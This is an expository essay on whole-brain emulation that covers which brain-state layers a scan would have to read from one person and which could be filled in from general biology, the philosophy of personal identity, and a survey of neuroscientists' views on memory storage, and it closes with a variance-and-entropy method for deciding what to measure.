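# Whole-brain emulation: what must be read from a particular person and what can be filled in from general biology

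## What a brain emulation is and the layers it would need

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that runs a brain's internal processes in enough detail to behave as that brain would. Nobody has built one of a human being. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the usual proposal, which is to scan one particular brain's structure in detail and build software from the scan that acts in essentially the same way as the original. People's stated reasons for wanting this range from trying out psychiatric treatments on a model to keeping a back-up copy of themselves.

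When an emulation is meant as a back-up copy of a person, it matters a great deal whose brain the software is running. No scan will capture everything, but much of what a scan misses is common to all human brains. Anyone planning a scan therefore has to sort a long list of quantities into those to read, which means measuring them in this person's brain, and those to fill in from what biologists know about human brains in general. Reading too few could produce a working human brain that doesn't match any particular person's, but trying to read too many could make the project impossible.

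### Neurons, synapses and glia

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, its main signalling cells. A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that collect input, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries output. The neuron holds a small voltage across its outer membrane. Protein pores in that membrane, called ion channels, open and close to control the flow of charged atoms. When the voltage near the base of the axon passes a threshold, channels there open in a runaway sequence and produce a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels down the axon. Neurons have different mixtures of ion channels, so two neurons can turn the same input into different trains of spikes.

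The axon ends in synapses, the junctions where a neuron passes signals to other cells. The forum essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives a figure of 170 trillion synapses for the human brain. At most synapses, an arriving spike makes the sending neuron release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a narrow gap and binds to proteins called receptors on the receiving cell. Some receptors are ion channels and shift the receiving cell's voltage within milliseconds, towards a spike (usually when the transmitter is glutamate) or away from one (usually when it is GABA). Others set off slower chemical reactions that alter how readily the cell fires or how its synapses change. Dopamine and serotonin act mostly in this slower way, and neuroscientists call them neuromodulators. The strength of a synapse is the size of the voltage change that one incoming spike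 produces. It changes with use, and most neuroscientists think memory depends largely on these changes.

Besides neurons, the brain contains glia. Astrocytes control the chemical surroundings of synapses, oligodendrocytes wrap axons in the insulating myelin that speeds up spikes, and microglia are immune cells that also clear away synapses. *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026), a review of brain wiring maps, describes glia as active participants in how circuits form, change and stay stable, though biologists used to treat them all as passive support.

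A cell type is a class of neurons or glia that share gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour. If all the cells of a type behave alike, a scan only needs to show each cell's type, and laboratory measurements from other brains can supply the rest. The number of types is unsettled. Sandberg and Bostrom counted about thirty named types of neuron but cited an estimate as high as 10,000, and Kyllmann and Keesey expect "lumpers" and "splitters" to keep arguing about it.

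### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, though many people use the words as synonyms. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target when given the same starting conditions and inputs, whatever its internal workings. An emulation does so by implementing the target's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

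Their example is a large language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can write convincingly in the author's style, with the author's opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. The diary contains only a small part of the output of its author's brain, and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages.

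Sandberg and Bostrom had earlier defined the distinction between simulation and emulation mathematically. A brain with state *x(t)* at time *t* and input *I* follows an update rule, *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and produces output *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A model with its own state *X*, update rule *F* and output rule *G* simulates the brain if its outputs match the brain's within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, *F* is the same as *f* apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, so a tiny error in the starting state would grow until the model no longer matched the original, and no model could meet the strict standard for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then behave in a way the original might have, even if the original perhaps behaved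 differently.

Nobody proposes to emulate a brain by tracking every atom. Emulation at a coarser level works only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a level whose behaviour does not depend on the fine detail beneath it. Lasers have this property, so physicists can predict the growth and decay of a laser's light modes without following individual atoms. Turbulent fluids lack it, and if the brain were like them in this respect, whole-brain emulation would be infeasible.

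Several current projects are called "digital twins", a term used for both simulations and models closer to emulation. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* reserves it for a model that researchers build from one person's brain data and keep updating. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) uses it for a model that predicts the brain's response to almost any sight or sound. Stanford plans to train another on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That imaging measures blood oxygenation and the magnetic fields of large groups of neurons, but doesn't show individual synapses. A model can learn to predict these signals without containing the circuits that cause them, which makes it a simulation in the sense above. Other twins start from physical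 structure, such as the main fibre tracts of a patient's brain, according to *Digital Twin Brain*, a paper on personalised psychiatry. These are closer to emulation, but only at the scale of whole brain regions.

### Six layers of the brain's state

Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that "there is no official list" of the components an emulation must model. He proposes a minimum of four: a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with experience. He says no existing model of any animal has all four.

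A list of measurements is easier to draw up if we divide the brain's state more finely, into layers that each hold one kind of information. The six layers below overlap in places. For instance, a receptor at a synapse belongs to both the synaptome and the receptor map.

| Layer | What it contains | Physical scale | How fast it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome | Which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses | Thinnest axons about 50 nanometres wide; longest ones cross the brain | Some connections within hours to days; most last for months or longer |
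| Synaptome | The size, strength and protein composition of each synapse | Mostly under a micrometre | Fractions of a second for brief adaptation; minutes to hours for lasting change |
| Cell state | What differs between cells of one type: ion channel levels, excitability, gene activity | Single molecules up to whole cells, tens of micrometres and more | Minutes to days, sometimes longer |
| Receptor maps | The density of each neurotransmitter receptor across regions, cells or synapses | One synapse up to regions centimetres across | Minutes at one synapse; days to years across a region |
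| Glial and homeostatic state | The condition of glia, and the set points (such as an average firing rate) to which cells and circuits return after disturbance | Gaps of about 20 nanometres between cells, up to whole circuits | Seconds for calcium signals in glia; days or longer for myelin and set points |
| Global physiology | Conditions that the whole brain shares: hormones, temperature, blood supply, sleep state | The whole brain and body | Seconds for some blood chemistry; hours for sleep and many hormones |

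The figures are orders of magnitude, several from Sandberg and Bostrom's survey and the rest from general neuroscience. The last column helps rule out some quantities as personal, because a memory that lasts forty years must be stored in something that lasts as long. But a quantity that lasts is not necessarily personal, because many slow-changing quantities, such as normal body temperature, are much the same in everybody.

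### Needed to run, or particular to one person

A layer may be necessary for any human brain to work yet contain nothing specific to one person. The spinal cord illustrates this distinction, though it is a body part rather than one of the six layers. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would likely need one, since the cord's circuits take part in standing, stepping and other movement. But they suggested that a single generic cord, scanned once, might serve for every emulation. The emulated brain would learn to use it much as patients relearn movement in rehabilitation, over months of subjective time in which the simulated body would be more or less paralysed. Some bodily skill would be lost, because spinal neurons learn. The emulation would probably still be the same person, since people with spinal injuries remain who they were.

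Much of the literature treats the two questions as one, though the 2008 report provided a basis for separating them. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, and it ranks possible achievements by level. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as humans do. The next level up is the "individual" emulation, whose activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and which keeps most of that brain's memories and skills. A model based on a particular person's brain can still fall well short of an individual emulation. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons. According to Schons, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. MRI is far too coarse to show single neurons, so nearly all the connections were educated guesses. The average simulated neuron had 600 synapses,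 a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

The roadmap also lists eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme by John Fiala, a workshop participant. They range from abstract information-processing modules at level 1 to quantum interactions within and between molecules at level 11. The levels most relevant to emulation lie in between. A level 4 model has spiking neurons and synapses with changing states. Level 5 adds ion channels, ion concentrations and voltages within each cell, level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, and level 7 adds proteins and gene expression. In an informal poll, most participants expected emulation to need something from level 4 to level 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that, at least at first, emulation might need some elements from levels 8 and 9, which describe protein complexes and their locations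 in the cell.

Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would take at least level 4, and that capturing everything ion channels and internal chemistry contribute to computation would probably take level 6 or deeper. If he is right, some of the detail a brain needs in order to run could lie below the level at which people differ in ways that matter. Other participants put the threshold for individual properties at level 5 or deeper. These estimates are weak evidence because they come from a poll of workshop guests, none of whom had data that could settle the question.

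The roadmap rates complications such as glia, body chemistry and undiscovered neuromodulators by how likely an emulation is to need them. It rates undiscovered neuromodulators "very likely" and glia "possible". It does not rate whether each quantity would have to come from the individual, which is the demanding part for someone planning a scan. Randal Koene, another workshop participant, criticized the report more broadly in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said that those involved largely agreed it was not a true roadmap, and that it dealt almost entirely with acquiring structural data. It left out system identification, the problem of working out what an unknown system does, which Koene regarded as fundamental to any choice of level.

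In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung separated shared from personal information more sharply: "You are your connectome plus models of neuron types". If neurons of one type behave alike in all normal brains, as engineers assume resistors of one kind do in any device, then emulations of many people could share one library of neuron models, and only the connectome would be unique to each person. Seung did not extend this to simple animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans*. Its roughly 300 neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every cell needs its own model and the wiring is a smaller share of the information needed.

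A rough count of information seems to support Seung. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows 100 bits for each synapse, or about two petabytes for a human brain. Settings such as firing thresholds and ion channel densities, at 1,000 bits for each neuron, add less than one per cent to that. But one per cent of two petabytes is still about twenty terabytes, which leaves ample room for differences between people, and the count does not show whether those settings vary from person to person within a neuron type. Seung assumed that they do not. He also noted that neurotransmitter can leak out of a synapse and act on distant neurons that the wiring diagram does not link to the source. If such signals prove critical to brain function, the connectome and a parts list will not be enough.

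The 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues is the fullest recent account of the field. It reviews three capabilities (recording activity, mapping structure and running models) in the roundworm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. It defines a "minimal brain emulation" using scales for features such as wiring accuracy, cell-type variety, plasticity and neuromodulation, and it calls a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. Meeting the minimum makes a model a candidate but does not show that it is faithful. Zanichelli and colleagues call the biological detail needed for faithfulness "a central, unresolved question" and expect experiments to settle it.

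They cover less than a planner of personal emulation would want. One of their scales for a model's outputs runs from no personality traits to a complete personality profile. But they say in the preface that they set aside questions of consciousness and "personality preservation", offer only a glimpse of neuromodulation and plasticity, and omit detailed treatment of gene expression and proteins, which make up much of the cell-state and receptor layers. They recommend a "detail-first" strategy: collect wiring, molecular and activity data from the same individual worms, fish and flies, and find out which factors a working model needs. Such experiments could show that leaving out a layer breaks the model. To learn whether one animal's values for that layer would work just as well in another, researchers would also have to swap values between individuals and check whether each model still behaves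 like its own original.

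## Deciding what must stay the same for it to be that person

Two teams planning to scan the same woman could agree on every fact of neuroscience and still list different things to measure, because they want to preserve different things about her. One team wants an emulation that can tell her grandchildren about her life, so it concentrates on whatever stores her memories of events. The other wants an emulation that will take bad news as she would, so it cares more about whatever sets her temper and anxieties. These may depend on different physical quantities.

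Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that the detail an emulation needs depends on the criterion of success. They defined a "person emulation" as one that emulates a particular mind, but their workshop left questions of identity aside, so the definition doesn't specify how much of that mind has to survive. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation research, says that even the criteria for medical uses depend on assumptions about the philosophy of mind. Jeffrey Brown, who builds AI tools for mapping brain wiring at MIT, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means.

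### Four candidates

Philosophers have discussed autobiographical memory, the memory of events in one's own life, more than any other candidate for what must stay the same. It is fairly easy to test by asking questions. Skills such as speaking or playing the piano are a separate candidate because they can survive the loss of autobiographical memory. Derek Parfit notes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that most people with amnesia forget their own past but still know how to talk or swim. A scan might therefore capture one kind of memory and miss the other.

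Temperament and values include how easily someone is frightened, whom they love and what they would refuse to do. Parfit wrote that he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a "quite different and obnoxious character". Many people would probably make the same choice, and for them a list of what must stay the same would omit the more important half if it covered only memory.

The last candidate is moment-to-moment behaviour, the exact words and movements someone would produce in a given situation. This standard is too strict, because small differences grow quickly in a chaotic system and people don't repeat themselves exactly either. A fairer demand is that the emulation keep the person's usual range of behaviour, such as how quickly she answers and how often she jokes.

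The emulation's own opinion about who it is won't help decide what must stay the same. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival, quotes one respondent's view that "Identity is as identity does". The respondent added that a faithful emulation of someone keen on uploading would, by definition, still be keen on it. But an emulation missing half of that person's childhood memories could be just as keen.

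### Psychological continuity

Parfit distinguishes qualitative identity, which means being exactly alike, from numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls may be exactly alike, but they are two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer exactly as it was, but it is still the same ball. Scanning is meant to achieve qualitative identity. Philosophers disagree about whether it could also achieve numerical identity, so that the emulation would *be* the person who was scanned.

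On the psychological view, it could. Parfit starts from direct connections between a person at two times: remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, keeping a belief or a desire. A person at one time is *strongly connected* to a person at another if they share at least half as many of these connections as hold from day to day in nearly every actual life. Strong connection fades over the years, and a woman of fifty may remember little of any week when she was thirty. Parfit therefore defines *psychological continuity* as an overlapping chain of strong connections, each day linked to the next. A later person is the same as an earlier one if such a chain joins them, it has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the earlier person.

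Whether a filled-in value is acceptable on this view depends on what counts as "the right kind of cause". Parfit's narrow version requires the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain, so no emulation passes. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause at all. Parfit describes a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall and later hears from his companion what the companion shouted just before it. Years afterwards he seems to remember the shout. His impression is accurate, but it isn't a memory, because it comes from his companion's later account. Similarly, a filled-in value that happens to match the person's own makes the model correct, but nothing in that person's brain caused the match, so only the widest version accepts it.

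The wide version still allows generic parts. Parfit, who favours the wider versions, compares them to an artificial eye that sends signals from a lens and a tiny computer down the optic nerve. Every patient could have the same model of eye, and what each one seemed to see would still depend reliably on what was in front of them. By the same reasoning, an emulation could use standard ion channel values and still preserve a personal memory, provided that whatever stores the memory was read from that person's brain and not filled in from averages.

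Parfit also argued that identity is not what we should care about. *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from the book, opens with a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact replica on Mars. A newer model leaves the original alive on Earth with a failing heart, able to talk to his replica by video. The replica is clearly someone else, yet Parfit holds that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. He reasons that identity over time consists only in physical and psychological continuity. In his view, once we know how much of each will remain, we know everything that will happen, and whether to call the result "me" is a question about language.

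The philosopher Mark Johnston objected that a fact can matter even if the smaller facts that make it up do not. By Parfit's reasoning, he said, everything would come down to particles, and since particles don't matter in themselves, nothing would matter. Parfit replied in *The Unimportance of Identity* that persons are linked much more closely to continuity than to particles. He argued that anyone who knew all about the continuities and understood the word "person" could work out the facts about persons, but nobody could do so from the movements of particles. This seems a fair answer to the charge that nothing would matter, but the conclusion is still hard to accept, and Parfit (1987) admitted that he would find it hard to believe if he were faced with his own replica.

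Parfit's Combined Spectrum is his closest case to a partly filled-in brain. Surgeons replace a larger and larger share of someone's cells with cells that are not exact copies, and the result is less and less like the patient, until at the far end it is a replica of Greta Garbo. Somewhere in the middle, Parfit thinks, "Would that be me?" has no answer. A brain filled in from averages would lie on a similar range, with a typical human brain at the far end instead of Garbo's. If Parfit is right, no one can discover by experiment the share of filled-in values at which someone stops being themselves, so the planner has to choose a limit.

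### Organisms and copies

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson denies that any scan could move a person into a computer. He argues that we appear to be animals, and that an animal is a material thing. It can replace its matter bit by bit but not all at once, and for the same reason nobody can send a dog by telegraph. The organism stays behind, whatever the scanner does to it. On this view, what the scan measures has no bearing on survival, because a scan that read every molecule would fail to move the person, just as one that filled in half of them would.

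Olson supports this with a story about two societies that each hold a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants a replica to question about his work, because it would be unkind to question Wittgenstein himself. The Austrian society wants Wittgenstein back. Both would have to do the same thing with the scan, so it is hard to see what could make one result the original and the other a copy.

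Olson also doubts that copying preserves what matters. If kidnappers copied his brain harmlessly and then offered to torture either him or the copy, he would much prefer them to torture the copy. I suspect that most people's reactions are the wrong standard here, since Parfit expected people to find his own view hard to believe, and Olson says he is "not very confident" about what such reactions show.

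Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute, "I am my body as much as I am my thoughts". Someone who feels this way, but accepts that a copy could be worth having, would want to include more of their own body in the list of what must stay the same.

Others hold that a copy is a new person, whether or not we are animals. The philosopher Susan Schneider told Nautilus that an upload "wouldn't be you", and that uploading would be suicide. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) describe a common form of this view, in which copying leaves the original person behind but gradually replacing the brain does not. They argue that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does.

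If a copy is a new person, filling it in from averages makes it resemble the original less closely. This loss of resemblance can still matter a great deal. In Parfit's story, the replica loves the dying man's wife and will finish his book, which gives the dying man some consolation. He would presumably find less consolation in a replica that had an average temperament and didn't remember the book's subject.

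The dispute over numerical identity therefore makes little difference to the list of what must stay the same. Someone who expects to wake up as the emulation and someone who only hopes to leave a good likeness both need to decide how close the likeness must be.

### A month's worth of change

Parfit's limit, half of a normal day's connections, is too loose for this purpose. Most of those connections are trivial, so an emulation could keep well over half of them and still lose all memory of a marriage. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a stricter limit, that a model's errors should stay below the brain's own noise, but it applies to brain states and is hard to translate into anything a family would recognize.

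A more usable tolerance is the amount the person typically changes over an ordinary month. The emulation passes on a trait if it differs from the person at the time of the scan by no more than that trait's typical monthly change. It has to pass on every trait separately, because otherwise an excellent memory could make up for a changed character.

The choice of a month is partly arbitrary, as Parfit's argument suggests any choice must be. Hardly anyone thinks they were a different person a month ago. A month is also long enough to include ordinary changes in mood and sleep, whereas a decade would allow for changed political views and forgotten friends.

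| What must stay the same | Ordinary change in a month | Examples of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Autobiographical memory | Details of recent days fade; major events and familiar people remain | Forgetting a brother's name; recalling a wedding that never happened |
| Skills | A little practice or a little rust | Groping for common words in one's first language |
| Temperament and values | Moods come and go and some opinions shift; deep attachments seldom do | A cautious person takes up gambling; a parent loses interest in the children |
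| Moment-to-moment behaviour | Wide variation with sleep, hunger and company | Reactions that fall outside the person's usual range, day after day |

These entries rest on everyday observation. To put numbers on them, researchers would have to test the same people twice, a month apart, and leave out any month in which the person had a stroke or was bereaved. They would also need reliable tests, because a personality questionnaire can give different scores on two days when nothing about the person has changed. If that noise is large enough, it will hide an emulation's faults.

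A more serious weakness of the tolerance is that small errors could all change the person in the same direction. In Parfit's Psychological Spectrum thought experiment, a surgeon flips switches in a patient's brain, each of which removes a few memories or slightly alters the patient's character. The first two switches make the patient more bad-tempered and less upset at seeing people killed. No single switch seems enough to end the patient's existence, but each makes the patient more like Napoleon, and after the last one nothing of the patient's own psychology remains.

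Filling in from averages could work like those switches. Someone may be unusually irritable because thousands of quantities in her brain each differ from the average in a way that makes her slightly more irritable. Replacing them all with typical values would remove all of those differences. Suppose 10,000 filled-in values each shift her irritability by a thousandth of the amount it normally changes in a month. If the shifts are independent and equally likely to go up or down, they mostly cancel, and the total will usually be around a tenth of a month's change. If they all go down, the total is ten times a month's change, which would make her much calmer.

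The limit therefore has to apply to the finished traits, since small errors in single quantities don't guarantee that the traits will meet it. Even an emulation that meets this limit might be slightly calmer, more conventional and more sociable than the original, with each difference smaller than the amount a person changes in a month. Anyone testing the finished model should therefore record the direction of each error as well as its size, and fail a model that leans towards the average on nearly everything. A person's irritable month usually passes, but an error built into an emulation may be permanent, so a fair test compares averages over several months.

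### Where neuroscientists think memory is stored

A tolerance for memory is of little use unless the planner knows which parts of the brain's structure hold memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists about this in *What are memories made of?* They wanted to check a well-known 2016 review's claim of a "clear consensus" that memories lie in particular groups of synapses.

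They emailed two groups between August and October 2024. The first was researchers who had published on engrams, the lasting physical traces of memories, which experimenters can now reactivate in mice. Of the 273 with working addresses, 33 replied (12.1 per cent). The second was drawn from the abstract booklets of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 replied (7.3 per cent). They offered respondents $75 or $20 for finishing the survey, and 230 finished.

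More than nine in ten of those contacted did not answer, so the sample may be unrepresentative. The invitation said only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that uploading enthusiasts were especially drawn to it. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which has a stake in preserved brains retaining memories.

In the survey, 70.5 per cent of respondents agreed that long-term memory consists primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. That supports putting the connectome and the synaptome at the top of the list, but not stopping there, because "primarily" leaves room for exceptions. A majority also thought that, in at least some instances, a scan would have to capture the types and locations of individual biomolecules to extract a memory.

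Respondents agreed less about whether structure is enough. They were asked whether anyone could in principle read at least one non-trivial memory, such as the route through a maze, from a static snapshot of an entire brain, complete down to its biomolecules. Of the respondents, 45.6 per cent thought so and 32.1 per cent did not. When asked what else might be needed, 46.5 per cent chose recordings of changing neural activity, even though long-term memories can survive a period in which that activity stops.

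Respondents also considered a brain preserved under ideal conditions by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it at very low temperature. Their median estimate of the chance that it would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories was 41 per cent. But the answers clustered near 10 per cent and near 75 per cent, so the median falls between two groups of respondents. The median was 30 per cent among engram specialists and 50 per cent in the conference group, though with so few specialists the difference could be due to chance.

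All of this is opinion, and some respondents called their own answers "wild speculation" in the comments. The survey treated memories of events and learned skills as one category. It didn't cover temperament or values, so a planner has no survey data for those parts of the standard.

Two of the questions closely match the choice between reading and filling in. In one, scientists have a detailed structural map of an individual animal's brain, but their activity recordings, including measurements of every cell subtype, come from other members of the species. The median estimate of the chance that they could build an emulation reproducing the animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40 per cent. In the other, they also have recordings from the animal's own brain cells, and the median rose to 62 per cent. Some of the increase may come from a better map rather than from the animal's own recordings,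 because only the second question specified a map fine enough to capture whatever scale matters for memory.

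## Testing whether a quantity must be read or can be filled in

The neuroscientists in that survey gave odds for a whole brain at once, but a planner has to decide about one quantity at a time. Four questions sort most of them:

1. Does the quantity differ between people, even in cells of the same type?
2. Do those differences alter something that has to stay the same, such as a memory or a temperament?
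3. Do they last?
4. Can the planner work out this person's value from another layer that the scan will cover anyway?

The scan has to read a quantity only if the answers to the first three questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no. If any answer is unknown, reading the quantity is safer, because most proposed scans destroy the brain, so it can't be measured again.

Some quantities can be filled in because they vary little between people. A given kind of ion channel, for example, opens at about the same speed in almost everyone, because almost everyone builds it from the same gene. Other quantities vary a lot between people but don't affect the result. Many neurons switch on a random handful of genes for proteins called protocadherins, which identify the cell and help its branches avoid one another. No two brains have the same set of these combinations, but an emulation already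 has a record of which branches belong to which cell, so it doesn't need them.

The third question rules out brain states that were only passing at the moment of the scan, such as the voltage across each membrane. Only the level of a quantity has to last. A synapse, for example, can stay strong for years even though it replaces most of its proteins within weeks.

The fourth question is easy to answer too generously. *Morphological details contribute to neuronal response variability within the same cell type* gave 15 reconstructed cells of one type identical electrical settings, so that only their shapes differed. Shape alone reproduced about 80 per cent of the range of spike heights seen in experiments, and about half the range of input resistance, which determines how far a given current moves a cell's voltage. A planner needs the value for each cell, and reproducing the range does not show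 that a cell's value can be worked out from its shape in a wiring scan. Even more basic properties can be missing from wiring data. The roundworm's connectome did not specify whether each synapse excites or inhibits, as Seung points out in the excerpt published by Scientific American.

### Variance and entropy

Researchers can put numbers on the first and third questions by measuring many cells in many people, more than once, and splitting up the variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly the typical distance. If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add:

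*V(total) = V(type) + V(person) + V(cell) + V(time) + V(error)*

*V(type)* is the variance between the averages of different cell types. *V(person)* is the variance between different people's averages for the same type, and *V(cell)* is the variance between cells of one type in one brain. *V(time)* is the variance of a single cell around its long-run level, and *V(error)* is the variance from instrument noise.

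The share of the lasting variation that cell type explains is

*R = V(type) / (V(type) + V(person) + V(cell))*

This fraction excludes change over time and measurement error because neither is a lasting fact about the person. If they were included, a noisy instrument would make a quantity look more personal than it is. A scan would have to find the residual variance, *V(res) = V(person) + V(cell)*.

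*R* depends on how finely biologists divide the types. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* sorts the fruit fly's neurons into types, reducing a graph of 131,811 cells to one of 8,453 types, or about 16 cells per type. One group modelled large parts of the fly's visual system with 734 free parameters by setting values for each type instead of each cell. Finer types leave less residual variation, but if every cell is its own type, as in the roundworm, filling in by type doesn't reduce the number of values needed.

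Most experiments can't separate *V(person)* from *V(cell)*, because they take only a few cells from each animal. Pastoll, Garden and colleagues (2020), in *Inter- and intra-animal variation in the integrative properties of stellate cells*, recorded 836 cells of one type from 27 mice, with a median of 35 cells from each. A cell's position explained none of the variance in its spike threshold, but position and the identity of the mouse together explained 51 per cent. The mice came from a single inbred strain, so inherited differences are an unlikely cause. Preparing each brain separately could account for some of the variation between mice, though that variation remained after the team allowed for who did the recording and how long the slice had been in the dish.

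Variance doesn't tell a planner how much data the scan would have to collect. The measure for that is conditional entropy, the average number of bits still needed to state a quantity *Q* once the cell type *T* is known:

*H(Q | T) = −Σ p(t) Σ p(q | t) log₂ p(q | t)*

Here *p(t)* is the fraction of cells that belong to type *t*, and *p(q | t)* is the fraction of cells of that type whose value, rounded to the nearest step of size *δ*, is *q*. If the values within a type follow a bell curve whose standard deviation *σ* is much larger than *δ*, the entropy is about *log₂(4.13 × σ / δ)*. If another layer *X* helps to predict the quantity, the entropy falls to *H(Q | T, X)*, which gives a quantitative answer to the fourth question. The scan can skip the quantity when this entropy is close to zero.

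The remaining uncertainty can differ greatly between cell types. *Combined statistical-biophysical modeling links ion channel genes to physiology* uses a related entropy to measure how loosely the recordings constrain a neuron model's settings. Among cells from the mouse motor cortex, this entropy was lowest for a group of inhibitory neurons called Pvalb cells. It was higher for another inhibitory group, Vip cells, which fire more variably but were also sparsely sampled.

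### The harm of not reading

Entropy takes no account of importance. The protocadherin tags would need a great many bits, and losing them would do no harm. To estimate harm, a planner also needs the sensitivity *s*, which is how far a trait moves when the quantity is wrong by one unit. The natural unit for the trait is the amount it typically changes in a month, since that is the tolerance for a finished emulation. Then

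*harm = s² × V(res)*

is the average squared error in the trait from filling in that one quantity with its type average. The square root of the harm is the typical error, and it should be well below 1, because many other quantities will add errors of their own.

Sensitivity is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The direct method is to alter the quantity in a working model and measure the effect, but no working model of a human brain exists. Early estimates would have to come from animals, or from drugs and gene variants that shift a quantity across a person's whole brain. The formula also assumes that doubling the error doubles the effect, which is reasonable for small errors but often wrong for large ones.

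The figures in the following table are invented for illustration. They give synapse strength in doublings, so a synapse one unit above another is twice as strong.

| | Firing threshold (mV) | Synapse strength (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| *V(type)* | 12 | 0.25 |
| *V(person)* | 1 | 0.01 |
| *V(cell)*, or between synapses of one type | 3 | 0.99 |
| *V(time)* | 1 | 0.25 |
| *V(error)* | 3 | 0.25 |
| Share explained by type, *R* | 12/16 = 75% | 0.25/1.25 = 20% |
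| Residual variance, *V(res)* | 4 | 1 |
| Step size, *δ* | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Entropy once type is known | About 4 bits | About 4 bits |
| Total for a human brain | 43 gigabytes | 85 terabytes |

About 4 bits remain to be found for each neuron's threshold and for each synapse, but the brain has about 2,000 times as many synapses as neurons. A planner concerned only with storage would read the thresholds and try hard to avoid reading the synapses. But filling in the synapses would do more harm than filling in the thresholds, at least for most of the variation in thresholds.

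### Why most errors cancel but a memory doesn't

Suppose that the speed at which a woman answers questions depends on 10,000 neurons of one type, and that an error of 1 mV in one neuron's threshold changes her speed by 0.0005 of its usual monthly change. As with the irritable woman in the previous section, errors in random directions mostly cancel, while errors in a shared direction accumulate. The cell-to-cell part, which has a variance of 3 in the table, is random. Its squared errors add up to 10,000 × 0.0005² × 3, or 0.0075, so the typical error in her speed is the square root of 0.0075, or about 0.09 of a month's change, which nobody would notice.

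The part that belongs to her as a person shifts all her neurons of this type in the same direction. If their thresholds are all 1 mV below the human average, the errors add up to five months' change. Although *V(person)* is the smallest of the lasting parts in the table, it causes nearly all the damage for this trait.

A shift that all the cells share is easy to measure. The scan could read the thresholds of 700 of her neurons and adjust the type average to match. With the table's figures, the mean of 700 readings would typically be wrong by 0.1 mV, which would reduce the error in her speed to the amount it changes in half a month. This requires the errors in the readings to be independent. If her thresholds all rise and fall with a hormone, 700 readings from one afternoon will share the same error.

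Reading only a sample of the synapses that store a memory can't recover it. Suppose that recalling her brother's name depends on another 10,000 synapses, and that learning it strengthened half of them by a tenth of a doubling and weakened the other half equally. The neurons that receive these signals are wired so that both changes count in favour of the name. The learned changes then add up to 1,000 units, while unrelated variation in the same synapses typically adds up to about 100, so the name stands out. If the emulation uses type averages instead, the total is zero. A sample would show only that the synapses' average strength is normal.

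In this example the memory accounts for 1 per cent of the residual variance, so a planner who looked only at variances might well discard it. Adding up the harm synapse by synapse would also mislead, because that method treats the errors as independent and gives about 100 units, a tenth of the true loss. The errors depend on their effects, because learning set each synapse's deviation according to what that synapse does.

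An experiment on artificial networks shows the same loss. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a small network to generate the 600,000 or so connection strengths of a larger one. The larger network then recognized 94 per cent of handwritten digits with no further training. When the researchers shuffled its connection strengths, keeping the same values but assigning them to different connections, it did no better than guessing. The shuffled network still learned unusually fast when trained, so the overall distribution of strengths was useful to some extent. An artificial network is much simpler than a brain, but the arithmetic behind the loss doesn't depend on biological detail.

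### Averages and random draws

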